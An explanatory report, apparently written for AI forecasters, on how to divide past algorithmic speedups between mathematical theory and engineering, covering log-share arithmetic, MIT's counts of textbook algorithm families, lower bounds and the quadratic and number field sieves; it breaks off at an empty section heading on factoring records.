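# How much past algorithmic progress came from mathematical theory and how much from engineering

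## What counts as theory and what counts as engineering

Algorithmic progress is better performance on a computing task with the hardware held fixed. Suppose a program written in 2005 takes an hour to plan a set of delivery routes, and a program written in 2025 plans the same routes on the same machine in a minute. The algorithmic progress is 60-fold, whatever the reason for it. A proof that a new method needs fewer steps would be a contribution from mathematical theory. Engineering contributions would include finding rules of thumb that work well on real road maps, writing more efficient code, and rearranging the work to suit the processor.

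The division of credit between theory and engineering matters to AI forecasters because some arguments for an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI improves AI at a rising rate) assume that automated theoretical discovery would yield large speedups. But theoretical discovery can accelerate without algorithms improving any faster. *Q* (2026), a survey of discovery rates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August that mathematical discovery had probably accelerated, while seven public records of algorithmic efficiency, including those for a chess engine and a compression prize, showed no clear acceleration. The survey predates the AI proofs of that autumn, and AI companies may be keeping their own efficiency gains secret.

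### Steps, constants and input size

An algorithm is a finite, well-defined sequence of steps that turns an input into an output. In *Theory and Practice of Algorithm Engineering*, Mendling, Depaire and Leopold (2021) distinguish an algorithm's design, which specifies how to do the task, from its implementation, the program a machine runs. One design can have many implementations, which can differ greatly in speed.

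The number of steps an algorithm takes usually depends on the input size, written n, such as the number of names to sort or digits to multiply. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives the example of a sorting method that takes 0.5(n² + n) steps to sort n file names, or 500,500 steps for 1,000 names. As n grows, the n² term becomes much larger than the n term, so computer scientists drop the n term. They also drop the multiplier 0.5 and write O(n²). O(n²) is the method's asymptotic complexity, and the dropped multiplier is its leading constant.

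Improving an algorithm's asymptotic complexity speeds it up more on larger inputs. Going from O(n) to O(log n), with logarithms to base 2, makes a task 2 times faster when n is 4, 4 times faster when n is 16, and about 50,000 times faster when n is a million.

An algorithm with a lower exponent can still need more operations on small inputs if its leading constant is higher. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) by the school method takes 2n³ − n² arithmetic operations. In 1968 Volker Strassen found a method that takes fewer than 7n^2.81 − 6n², but McGeoch (2001) points out in *Experimental Analysis of Algorithms* that it uses fewer operations than the school method only when n is above 654.

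The figure of 654 is itself theoretical. Under a 2010 blog post by the computer scientist Richard Lipton, readers argued about where the crossover lies in practice. Michael Mitzenmacher, who sets Strassen's method as a programming exercise, put it in the tens, provided the program switches back to the school method once the blocks get small. Others replied that the school method suits modern processors far better, since it reads memory in a regular pattern and lets the chip do several multiplications in one instruction. One of them calculated that if this makes the school method 10 times faster, Strassen's lower exponent makes up the difference only at about 155,000 rows. These estimates differed because of tuning and hardware, and nobody disputed the mathematics.

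*Galactic Algorithms* (Lipton, 2010) gave that name to methods with excellent asymptotic behaviour that nobody uses to compute anything. One example is the algorithm of Harvey and van der Hoeven in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, which achieves a running time that Schönhage and Strassen conjectured in 1971. Its new recursive step begins only when the numbers have at least 2 to the power 1729¹² bits, a count that would take more than 10³⁸ digits to write out. For smaller numbers, the algorithm uses any convenient older method. Harvey and van der Hoeven did not try to shrink the constants, because their aim was to prove the bound. The result is a landmark theorem, but it gives no speedup on any input that exists.

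Theorists mostly prove bounds for the worst case, the input of a given size that takes longest, partly because this requires no assumptions about which inputs will occur. Typical inputs can take much less time. Sanders's *Algorithm Engineering* gives the example of the simplex algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints. Simple versions of simplex need exponential time on specially constructed inputs, but in practice the number of iterations grows only linearly. Conversely, for the problem of pushing as much flow as possible through a network, the algorithm with the best asymptotic bound performs much worse in practice than theoretically inferior ones.

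### Dividing the algorithmic part

Most studies of computing progress divide it into hardware and algorithms. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old logic solvers on a new computer and new solvers on an old one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites an estimate that mixed-integer optimization, where some quantities must be whole numbers, became 1,000 times faster, with a factor of 50 from better solvers and a factor of 20 from better machines.

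In such comparisons, "algorithms" means everything except the machine. This definition is sensible for asking whether buying computers or improving software helped more, but it cannot show what theory contributed, because a new theorem and a tidier memory layout both count toward the same 50. The algorithmic part has to be divided again, into four sources.

A theoretical result is a new mathematical idea or proof. It may be an algorithm with a proven faster running time, such as Strassen's for matrix multiplication, or a lower bound, which is a proof that no algorithm can solve a problem in fewer than some number of steps. A lower bound doesn't speed anything up directly, but it can keep researchers from searching for an algorithm that doesn't exist.

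A heuristic is a rule that programmers keep because it works in tests, without a proof that it must. Logic solvers use many heuristics to decide which variable to try next, when to abandon a search and restart, and which intermediate conclusions to throw away.

Implementation is how programmers write a given algorithm as a program, including its data structures, memory use, parallelism and tuning. In the exchange over Strassen's method, one commenter estimated that an afternoon's work on the school method makes it roughly 10 times faster than three plain loops. Most of that work is transposing one matrix beforehand and multiplying in blocks, which leaves the number of multiplications unchanged but means the processor rarely has to wait for memory.

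Hardware fit is the gain from matching a method to operations that a particular kind of chip does fast, such as multiplying four adjacent pairs of numbers with a single instruction. It can be hard to distinguish from implementation, so a rough test is to run the program on a different kind of chip and count the gains that disappear as hardware fit.

The fit between algorithms and hardware also blurs the older split between the two. Fichte and colleagues concede that nobody can separate them entirely, because programmers exploit new chip features and chip designers design chips to suit modern algorithms.

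Published comparisons can also mix the effects of theory and implementation. Mendling and colleagues cite Kriegel and others (2017), who showed that many apparent algorithmic improvements can be achieved by optimizing the implementation alone. Inventors of a method have much more reason to optimize their own code than code for competing methods, so a new algorithm's measured advantage may be an upper limit on what the new idea contributed.

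### Log shares

Suppose a task that once took 1,000 hours now takes one hour on the same machine, because a theoretical result made it 10 times faster, better implementation 20 times and new heuristics 5 times. These speedups multiply, so the total is 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000.

Counting hours saved would be a poor way to divide the credit. If the heuristics came last, they cut 5 hours to 1 and saved 4 hours. Had they come first, they would have cut 1,000 hours to 200 and saved 800, though they made the program 5 times faster either way. Logarithms avoid this by turning multiplication into addition. To base 10, the logarithms of 10, 20 and 5 are 1, 1.30 and 0.70, and they add up to 3, the logarithm of 1,000. The log share of a source is the logarithm of its own speedup factor divided by the logarithm of the total:

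log share = log(factor from one source) / log(total factor)

The theory share, meaning the log share of algorithmic progress that comes from theoretical results, is 1/3, or 33%. Implementation accounts for 43% and heuristics for 23%, and the percentages add up to 99% because of rounding. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the shares.

The same arithmetic can divide the gain between algorithms and hardware. With a 50-fold gain from solvers and a 20-fold gain from machines, algorithms account for 57% of the 1,000-fold total. The theory share of the solver gain could still be anything from zero to all of it.

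### Overlap, order and size

Log shares are this clear-cut only if each improvement multiplies the speed by the same factor regardless of which others are in place, and often that isn't true. Suppose the theoretical result and the heuristics both work partly by skipping the same useless steps. The theoretical result alone still gives a 10-fold gain and the heuristics alone a 5-fold gain, but together they give 20-fold instead of 50-fold. If the implementation gain is unaffected, the total drops from 1,000-fold to 400-fold, and the shares now depend on the order in which an analyst adds or removes the improvements.

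| Way of dividing the credit | Theory | Implementation | Heuristics | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add theory before heuristics | 38% (10×) | 50% (20×) | 12% (2×) | 100% |
| Add heuristics before theory | 23% (4×) | 50% (20×) | 27% (5×) | 100% |
| Average the two orders | 31% | 50% | 19% | 100% |
| Remove each one alone from the finished program | 23% (4×) | 50% (20×) | 12% (2×) | 85% |

Crediting the two overlapping improvements in order of adoption counts the steps that both would have skipped toward whichever came first. Theory's share is therefore either 38% or 23% for the same finished program, depending on that order.

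The last row of the table is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system and measures how much worse it performs. Removing the theoretical result makes the finished program 4 times slower, and removing the heuristics makes it 2 times slower. Each component partly compensates for the removal of the other, so the ablation leaves 15% of the progress unattributed.

Improvements can also reinforce each other. Suppose a theoretical method gives a 2-fold gain when programmed naively, programming work gives the old method a 5-fold gain, and the two together give a 40-fold gain. Theory's log share is then 19% if it comes first and 56% if it comes last. Here, the shares measured by ablation add up to more than 100%. Removing theory reduces the gain by a factor of 8 and removing the programming work reduces it by a factor of 20, which makes log shares of 56% and 81%, or 138% in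 total before rounding.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each component's contribution over every possible order of adding the components, so the contributions always sum to 100%. It is probably the fairest rule available, but it requires a measurement for every combination of components, and a program with ten components has 1,024 combinations. It also includes orders that never happened, some of them impossible, such as tuning a method before it was invented.

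Input size affects the theory share just as much, so a share quoted without an input size means very little. If theory improves an algorithm from O(n) to O(log n) and engineering adds a constant 100-fold speedup, the theory share, ignoring leading constants, is 13% at n = 4, 23% at n = 16 and 70% at n = 1 million.

### Hard cases

Better measurement would, in principle, settle the order problem. In other cases, people would still disagree about what to call theory even if the measurements were perfect.

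Old theory sometimes sits unused for decades. In 1960 Robert Gallager's doctoral dissertation described low-density parity-check codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. Decoding them took too much computation for the machines of the day, and engineers largely ignored them until researchers rediscovered them in 1996. They are now widely used. Dating progress by publication puts the gain from these codes in 1960, when they had little practical use, while dating it by adoption puts the gain in the 1990s and makes it look like a product of faster chips. The gain required both the theory and the faster chips, so this is another case of improvements that help each other. Optimization solvers were similarly late to adopt cutting planes, another old piece of mathematics.

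A proof may also come after a method has succeeded. People had used simplex for decades when Spielman and Teng showed that small random changes to the numbers in a linear program are enough to make simplex's expected running time polynomial. Their technique, smoothed analysis, explained why simplex was fast but did not make it faster. Such explanations can still lead to better algorithms. Beier and Vöcking used the same kind of analysis to explain why computers solve the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit) so efficiently in practice, and according to Sanders, their result later helped improve the best knapsack solvers.

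In other cases theory guides the design of a heuristic but doesn't guarantee its results. Simulated annealing searches for a good solution by accepting some bad moves early on and fewer as a "temperature" falls. Mathematicians have proved that it finds the best solution if the temperature falls slowly enough. That takes too long in practice, so practitioners lower the temperature faster, which gives up the guarantee but usually still produces good answers. Galactic algorithms can have a similar influence. Lipton defends them partly because their techniques turn up later in algorithms that people use, and Harvey and van der Hoeven suggest that a highly optimized implementation of one ingredient of their multiplication method might beat existing software for certain Fourier transforms.

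Sanders would probably object to separating theory from engineering, because he describes algorithm engineering as a cycle of design, analysis, implementation and experiment, with theory as one ingredient. His own example supports this view. The task is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network too large for a computer's main memory, so the running time depends mainly on disk access. Sanders and his colleagues used an algorithm by Sibeyn. It has a short proof, but by the usual theoretical standard it was a step backwards, because its proved bound is worse than those of earlier methods by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the ratio of network size to memory size. On real machines that logarithm is a small constant, and Sibeyn's algorithm needs at least 4 times fewer disk accesses than the earlier methods.

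This is a good reason to distrust an estimate of theory's share that is given to the nearest percent. The question is still meaningful, because some gains clearly needed a theorem and others didn't.

### A narrow and a broad definition

On the narrow definition, a speedup counts as theoretical only if it comes from a method with a proven better worst-case asymptotic complexity for the same exact problem, and only at input sizes that occur in practice. Sherry and Thompson use a similar criterion, without the condition on input size. They exclude versions of an algorithm that only spread the same work over many processors or only save memory. They also exclude methods that give approximate answers, which is a large omission because the gains from approximation can exceed those from parallel computing by many orders of magnitude, according to *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*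 (2026).

The broad definition credits theory with any speedup that depends on an identifiable mathematical idea or proof, no matter how late programmers adopted it and whether or not the proof guarantees the speedup. The idea or proof must be identifiable because nearly every program contains some mathematics, so the definition would otherwise include nearly every speedup. Anyone who credits a speedup to theory should be able to name the result and explain why an engineer who didn't know it would have missed the speedup.

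Strassen's method counts under both definitions when the matrices are large enough for it to be faster. Simplex, Gallager's codes, Sibeyn's algorithm and approximation methods with proved error limits count only under the broad one. The galactic multiplication algorithm adds nothing under either, because both definitions count speedups and it has not produced one. A restart rule found by trial and error and multiplying matrices in blocks to suit the memory both fall outside the two definitions. Simulated annealing is a judgement call, because the theorem is easy to name but showing that practitioners needed it is much harder.

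The choice of definition can change the answer a lot. In the invented 1,000-fold example, if the 5-fold gain from heuristics depended on a theorem about typical inputs, the theory share would rise to 57% under the broad definition but stay at 33% under the narrow one.

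## Counts of theoretical improvements in textbooks and papers

In 2010 the US President's council of science advisers wrote that in many areas better algorithms had brought far larger gains than faster processors. Sherry and Thompson, both at MIT, objected that the council had relied on a single example, software for linear programming. To check the claim across computer science, they counted the theoretical improvements in algorithms for problems found in the field's textbooks.

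The two researchers began with the coursework of 20 leading university departments and chose 11 subfields that most of them teach, from databases to bioinformatics. For each subfield they selected one prominent textbook per decade since the 1960s. Some subfields are too young to have early textbooks, so the total was 57. The algorithms for a problem counted as an "algorithm family" if a textbook author thought the problem important enough to discuss and at least one research paper had addressed it. The researchers then traced the families' histories through more than 1,137 papers. They identified 113 families, averaging eight algorithms each.

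Most of those algorithms don't count as improvements. An algorithm counts only if it solves the problem exactly, runs on an ordinary rather than a quantum computer, and has a lower worst-case asymptotic complexity than any earlier algorithm in its family. The average family had only 1.44 such improvements after its first algorithm.

### One family at two input sizes

The size of an improvement is a ratio of step counts at a chosen input size n, and the yearly rate spreads that ratio over t years:

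improvement = steps of the old algorithm at n / steps of the new algorithm at n

yearly rate = improvement^(1/t) − 1

The clock starts no earlier than 1940. Otherwise algorithms that go back to ancient Greece would have average rates close to zero.

The maximum subarray problem asks for the unbroken stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. Ulf Grenander proposed it in 1977 along with a brute-force solution that adds up every possible stretch separately, which takes O(n³) steps. He soon cut this to O(n²), and Shamos reached O(n log n) by repeatedly dividing the list. In 1982 Kadane found an O(n) algorithm that reads the list only once. At each number it works out the best sum ending there, which is either the number alone or the number added to the best sum ending just before it. Nobody can improve on O(n), because any algorithm has to read the whole list.

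Ignoring leading constants, going from n³ to n steps is an improvement by a factor of n², which is a million for a list of 1,000 numbers and a trillion for a list of a million. On a machine that does a billion steps a second, the short list would take about a second with brute force and a microsecond with Kadane's algorithm. The long list would take about 32 years with brute force and a millisecond with Kadane's algorithm. Spread over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, when the study's data end, these improvements equal compound yearly rates of 39% for the short list and 93% for the long one.

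These rates are averages over a period in which the whole gain came in the first five years. The average has been falling since then, and extending t to 2026 lowers the 93% to 76%.

### How the families compare with hardware

Sherry and Thompson measured hardware progress using scores on SPECInt, a standard benchmark of processor speed. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of their study, puts the hardware gain since 1978 at 50,000-fold, which is about 32% a year over the 39 years to 2017.

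| Input size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median family's gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Compounded over 40 years, the median rates give speedups of about 10 times for inputs of a thousand items, 270 times for a million and 19,000 times for a billion, against about 67,000 times for hardware. The median algorithm family overtakes hardware only at inputs of about a trillion items. The share of families that matched or beat hardware was 18% at a thousand items, 30% at a million and 43% at a billion. The two researchers' summary cites the 30% to 43% range "for moderate-sized problems", though many people would call a thousand items moderate too.

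Just under half the families improved little or not at all, even for large inputs, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The median therefore lies close to the edge of the group that barely improved, so how the researchers drew the boundaries between families could affect it. However, the medians were identical in the earlier draft, which had 128 families. The shares that beat hardware in that draft were 17%, 30% and 45%.

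### From exponential to polynomial time

In most of the 14%, the family's first algorithm took exponential time, meaning that each extra item multiplies the work, and a later one took polynomial time, such as n² or n³. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021), MIT's account of the study for general readers, compares exponential work to guessing the combination of a lock, since a thief could try every setting of four dials but not of 50.

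Algorithms for matrix chain multiplication improved from exponential to polynomial time. When a program multiplies several matrices in a row, the order of the multiplications affects the amount of work but not the answer, and the problem is to find the order that takes the least work. Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, gives an example with three matrices of sizes 6×5, 5×8 and 8×4. Starting with the first two takes 432 multiplications in total, and starting with the last two takes 280. Brute force checks every order, which takes exponential time. In 1973 Godbole reached O(n³) with dynamic programming, which solves short sections of the chain and reuses the results for longer ones. Hu and Shing reduced this to O(n log n) in the early 1980s.

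The size of this jump depends on the length of the chain. Ten matrices allow 4,862 orders, so going from checking them all to n³ = 1,000 steps is roughly a 5-fold gain. A hundred matrices allow about 2 × 10⁵⁶ orders, and the gain is about 10⁵⁰-fold. If programmers also made the code 100 times faster, the theory share would be about 26% for ten matrices and 96% for a hundred. But the 96% comes from a comparison with a program that nobody could have run. The sensible comparison would be with a rule of thumb that gives a slightly worse order, which people would have used without the theoretical result.

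The study does not count improvements from one exponential algorithm to another, because at n = 1 billion, going from 2²ⁿ to 2ⁿ steps is an astronomical improvement on paper but leaves the task impossible. This is reasonable for the sizes in the table, but it can exclude large gains on small inputs. At n = 40 and a billion steps a second, the same improvement would cut a computation from 38 million years to 18 minutes. Since 31% of families started out exponential, the count may understate how much theory has helped with small cases of very hard problems.

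### The slowdown since the 1970s

Published improvements peaked in the 1970s, when researchers founded 23 new algorithm families and improved 34% of the existing ones, by Sherry and Thompson's count. By the 2010s, the share of families that improved had fallen to 7%, according to Liu, who worked with the same group. From 1940 to 2019, a family whose best algorithm took n³ steps had only a 1.55% chance per year of improving to n².

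Sherry and Thompson suggest several possible reasons: some families may have reached their theoretical optimum, researchers may have already found the easy improvements, or approximate methods may have drawn attention away from exact ones. They add that researchers could equally have turned to approximation because exact algorithms had stopped improving.

Liu collected lower bounds for the 113 families to test the idea that they have reached their optimum. Sorting by comparisons shows how such a bound works. A list of n names can be in any of n! orders, where n! is 1 × 2 × ... × n. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders, and a sorting method needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. For 1,000 names that is 8,530. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, needs at most 8,977, so a better method could save at most 5% of them. The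 bound applies only to methods that compare items, so it doesn't limit counting sort, which tallies how often each value occurs and works when the items are whole numbers in a limited range.

Of the 113 families, 64% have an algorithm whose asymptotic complexity matches the lower bound. For another 15%, the gap is smaller than a factor of n, so Liu concludes that more than three-quarters of the families are optimal or close to it. This is a generous definition of "close", since it includes a gap of √n, which is a factor of 1,000 when n is 1 million. A later summary by the same group, in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, puts the share of optimal families at only "around half".

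The 64% also includes NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Liu counts these as optimal if their best algorithms are exponential. This assumes P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture that implies they have no polynomial algorithm. Better exponential algorithms could still exist. Going from 2ⁿ to 1.5ⁿ steps would make an algorithm about 3 trillion times faster at n = 100, but the problem would count as "optimal" both before and after. For other families, the lower bounds are probably too weak. Often the only known bound is the time it takes to read the input, so an algorithm that appears to fall short of optimal may already be optimal, though no one has proved it.

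About 15% of the lower bounds depend on a conjecture. One such bound is for sequence alignment, the problem of finding the fewest single-letter edits that turn one string into another. Vintsyuk had an O(n²) algorithm by 1968, and in 2015 two teams proved that no algorithm can do substantially better if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is roughly that, for the hardest logic problems, no method is much faster than trying every combination. Two other conjectures listed in Algorithm Wiki, the group's public database, are the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both in October 2026 with the help of an AI-generated proof, but Liu's count doesn't use either of them.

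Optimality probably explains much of the slowdown but not all of it. If 64% of families could not be improved further, a 7% improvement rate across all families means about 19% among the rest. That is well below the 1970s rate of 33% or 34%, which would have been higher if the count had excluded families that were already optimal. The sample may also exaggerate the decline, because textbook problems are the ones researchers have studied longest, as Liu notes, and newer problems with more room for improvement may not have reached the textbooks yet.

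### Do better algorithms have worse constants?

All the improvement figures leave out leading constants. If algorithms with lower asymptotic complexity tend to have larger constants, as the best-known fast methods for matrix multiplication do, the figures are too high.

Sherry and Thompson checked this by counting steps with the constants included. Only 11% of the papers reported a step count, so where they could, Sherry and Thompson worked out the rest from pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. Counting sort, for example, has four loops that each run through the input, so it takes 4n steps. They obtained counts for both the first and last algorithms in 65% of families. Including the constants barely changed the improvement. In families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constants even shrank, by 28% on average.

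This is good evidence for those families, but the other 35% are unlikely to be a random sample. Complicated algorithms are harder to reconstruct and more likely to have large constants, as the two researchers acknowledge. A step count also leaves out the time processors spend waiting for memory.

The two measures can differ greatly, as they do for a recent algorithm for the single-source shortest path problem, which is to find the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. When each point has only a few links, Dijkstra's algorithm from 1959 takes O(n log n) steps, and in 2025 Duan and colleagues reduced this to O(n log^(2/3) n). For a network of 33.5 million points, dividing the first bound by the second gives a 2.9-fold speedup.

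Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025), in *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, wrote that algorithm and Dijkstra's in C++ and timed them on random networks, grids and US road maps. They also found and repaired a flaw in the published method, which its inventors confirmed. The new algorithm was predicted to be 2.9 times faster than Dijkstra's on random networks of 33.5 million points, but it was 3.8 times slower, taking 84 seconds to Dijkstra's 22.

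The new algorithm gains on Dijkstra's as networks grow, but extremely slowly. Its theoretical advantage is the cube root of log n, so if its constant is 5 times larger than Dijkstra's, it is faster only above about 10³⁸ points. Castro and colleagues estimate that their own version would need far more than 10⁶⁷ points to be faster. For now it is a galactic algorithm, though better code could shrink the constant, and *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) and *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) have continued the theoretical work. One case can't overturn an average over dozens of families, but it suggests that the constants check, which compares the first algorithm in a family with the last, may be a poor guide to the newest improvements, where the asymptotic gains are small and the methods intricate.

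### Approximation, parallel computing and memory

The MIT group has since studied several kinds of progress that the original count left out. Its survey of approximation, *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, covers 118 problems (the original 113 plus five created by splitting ambiguous families). About 20% of them have benefited from approximate algorithms with a proved limit on the error. Between 85% and 90% get no noticeable speedup at any input size or error tolerance in the survey, but some go from exponential to polynomial time.

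One of those is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. An approximate algorithm that takes n³ steps for n stops is guaranteed to find a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, and it can handle 100,000 stops in minutes. Accepting approximate answers also raises the share of problems with a linear-time algorithm from 35% to 43%.

As improvements to exact sequential algorithms slowed, parallel improvements became more common. Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, found that since the 1980s more problems have had parallel improvements than sequential ones. Most of these parallel algorithms divide the work among processors without improving the asymptotic complexity. This typically makes them 10 to 100 times faster on a personal computer and up to about a million times faster on a supercomputer. The speedup counts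 as algorithmic progress when the machine already has the processors.

Progress on memory has been slower. In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) examined more than 800 algorithms. They worked out the memory use of most of them themselves, because only 14% of the original papers had analysed it. Nearly 80% of algorithm families have had no asymptotic reduction in memory use since their first algorithm. One reason is that there was often little to save, since 84% of families already have an algorithm whose working memory grows no faster than the input. In the 20% that improved, the reduction for large inputs outpaced growth in the speed of memory chips, which has been only about 3% a year since 2000.

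An algorithm that takes fewer steps can need more memory, which matters for the original count. In 17% of families, programmers now have to choose between the algorithm with the fewest steps and the one that needs the least memory, and Rome and colleagues found that this share has been rising by 1.8 percentage points per decade. The algorithm with fewer steps may run slower if the data no longer fit in the processor's fast memory.

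### Why the counts cannot give a theory share

Sherry and Thompson measured only theoretical improvements, so theory's share of the progress in their data is 100% by construction. Finding theory's real share of the total speedup would require records of how much faster the programs in use became, which algorithms they used and when programmers adopted them.

The count also applies the same input sizes to every family. A list of a million numbers is ordinary, but a chain of a million matrices isn't, and the compilers and databases that use matrix chain methods probably deal mostly with short chains. The count also gives every family equal weight, so sorting, which computers do constantly, counts the same as the n-queens problem, a puzzle about placing chess queens so that none attacks another. The finding that 30% of families beat hardware at n = 1 million therefore describes theory's typical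 effect across a syllabus, which could be far from its effect on the computing people do.

The study gives strong evidence of how much theory could speed up exact computation if inputs were large and programmers adopted every improvement. For large inputs, the potential gain is at least comparable to that from four decades of faster chips in a substantial minority of families, and far larger in about one in seven.

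The count can leave out almost all the progress in families that it records as barely improving. For the travelling salesman problem, researchers have found the provably shortest route through 85,900 stops, though by worst-case reasoning even 100 are often out of reach. Finding it took 136 years of processor time and an analysis tailored to that one set of stops, not a reduction in worst-case complexity. The problem scores zero in the count because every known exact algorithm for it takes exponential time.

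## Long-run records in factoring, simulation and chess

Performance records reflect all improvements in programs, whatever their source, so they include gains that a count of theorems misses. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers records for logic solving, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning. In many of these areas, algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of the total gain on a log scale.

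Most of these estimates come from subtraction. Grace took the overall improvement, estimated how much of it came from faster hardware, and credited the rest to algorithms. If the hardware estimate is too low, the algorithmic estimate is too high by the same amount.

In the table, Elo points measure playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76% against them. A stone is a unit of handicap in Go.

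| Domain | Source of the series | Rate of progress | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic solving | Three competitions, 2007 to 2011 | 5–15% a year | The problems changed between competitions |
| Chess and Go | Rating lists, tournaments, experts' guesses | 50 Elo points a year; one stone a year | The value of faster hardware is uncertain |
| Factoring | Largest number factored | 5.5 digits a year | No limit on the computing time spent |
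| Physics simulation | A 2004 report arguing for more simulation | About equal to hardware | The report's examples probably favour fast progress |
| Optimization | Mostly solver developers' own tests | Doubling every year for some integer programs | Fast progress is what drew attention to the problem |
| Machine learning | Speech, translation and vision contests | Steeply diminishing gains in accuracy | Accuracy doesn't convert into speed |

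Logic solvers improved much more slowly than hardware, and integer programming improved faster, so "50 to 100%" is a rough middle of very different rates. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated the estimate "with low confidence". Grace warned that people tend to chart problems on which progress was fast. Logic solvers, for example, appear to have improved much faster on problems chosen in hindsight than in competitions.

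### The quadratic sieve

Factoring is the best of the six domains for separating theory from engineering, because it had one major change of method and the running-time formulas for both the old and new methods are known. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number N into its two prime factors. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of challenge numbers, and most factoring records since then have been for numbers on that list. Each name includes the number's length, either in decimal digits, as in RSA-250, or in bits, as in RSA-896, which has 270 digits.

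The quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981, looks for two squares, x² and y², that leave the same remainder when divided by N. N then divides x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y). Often one prime factor of N divides x − y and the other divides x + y. The greatest common divisor of N and x − y is then one of the two primes, and a computer can find it almost instantly.

The method works as follows for N = 1,649:

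1. Square the whole numbers just above the square root of N, which is about 40.6, and subtract N. The results for 41, 42 and 43 are 32, 115 and 200.
2. Keep the results that have only small prime factors. These are called smooth numbers. Here 32 = 2⁵ and 200 = 2³ × 5² are smooth, while 115 = 5 × 23 is not if the limit is below 23.
3. Find smooth results whose product is a square, meaning that every prime appears in it an even number of times. 32 × 200 = 2⁸ × 5² = 80².
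4. Multiply the matching starting numbers. 41 × 43 = 1,763, which leaves a remainder of 114. So 114² and 80² leave the same remainder, and the greatest common divisor of 1,649 and 114 − 80 = 34 is 17. The other factor is 97.

For a large N, smooth results are extremely rare, and dividing each result by every small prime would take too long. Sieving avoids this because if 5 divides one result, it also divides the result five places further along, so the program can move through the list in steps of five. Step 3 also becomes a big computation, because finding a combination in which every prime appears an even number of times requires solving a system of equations with millions of unknowns.

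### The number field sieve

The quadratic sieve is limited because its candidates have about half as many digits as N, and large numbers are seldom smooth. The number field sieve, which grew out of an idea John Pollard circulated in 1988, replaces each candidate with two much smaller numbers. Both must be smooth, but that is still more likely than one very large number being smooth.

1. Choose a whole number m and a polynomial f so that N divides f(m). A simple way is to write N in base m. In base 11, 1,649 has the digits 1, 2, 6 and 10, which gives f(x) = x³ + 2x² + 6x + 10, and f(11) is 1,649.
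2. For many pairs of small whole numbers a and b, compute a − bm and b³f(a/b), which is also a whole number. Sieve for pairs that make both numbers smooth.
3. The second number stands for a − bθ in an enlarged number system that contains a root θ of the polynomial. Solve a system of equations to find a set of pairs whose product is a square both among ordinary numbers and in the enlarged system.
4. Replace θ with m. This turns the square in the enlarged system into an ordinary square that leaves the same remainder as the other one, and the greatest common divisor finishes the job as before.

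With lower-order terms dropped, the two methods take about this many steps, where ln is the natural logarithm:

quadratic sieve: exp[ (ln N)^(1/2) × (ln ln N)^(1/2) ]

number field sieve: exp[ 1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) ]

Since ln N is proportional to the length of N, the important change is that the power of ln N falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Dividing the first formula by the second gives the theoretical speedup.

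| Size of N | Speedup from the number field sieve |
|---|---|
| 412 bits (124 digits) | 1 |
| 512 bits (155 digits) | 4 |
| 829 bits (250 digits) | 265 |
| 896 bits (270 digits) | 640 |
| 1,024 bits (309 digits) | 3,400 |

The number field sieve replaced the quadratic sieve as the record-setting method close to the size at which the formulas for their running times give equal values. In April 1994 the quadratic sieve set a record by factoring a 129-digit number, and two years later the number field sieve factored a 130-digit number. By the formulas, the two computations should have taken about the same computer time, but according to *Factorization of RSA-130* (1996) the second took "only a fraction" of the time of the first.

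Recent computations also suggest that 640 is too low. *cuda-mpqs* (Heinrichs and Januszewski, 2026) describes a quadratic sieve for graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel) that factored a 512-bit number in July 2026 in about 700 GPU-hours. That was 49,000 times as long as it took to factor a 100-digit number, while the formula predicts 33,000 times. Extending the formula to 862 bits gives roughly 800,000 GPU-years for the quadratic sieve. The number field sieve factored a number of that size in September 2026 in about 13 GPU-years. The ratio is about 60,000, whereas the formulas predict 410. This is a long extrapolation that compares programs by different people on possibly different chips, and some of the gap is surely due to engineering.

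Neither formula is a proved bound. Both rest on assumptions about how often smooth numbers turn up, so the number field sieve counts as theory only under the broad definition. The best established bound, from 1992, has a power of 1/2. In November 2026 Google posted a candidate proof of a bound with a power of 1/3, written by its multi-agent AI system Cogentic. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that Google had not yet released the computer-checkable version. The new algorithm's constant is 105, compared with 1.923 for the number field sieve. By the formulas, it is faster than methods with a power of 1/2 only above about 60 trillion bits, and it is always slower than the number field sieve. Even if the proof holds, the algorithm is galactic and adds nothing to the theory share under either definition.

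### Factoring records since the number field sieve

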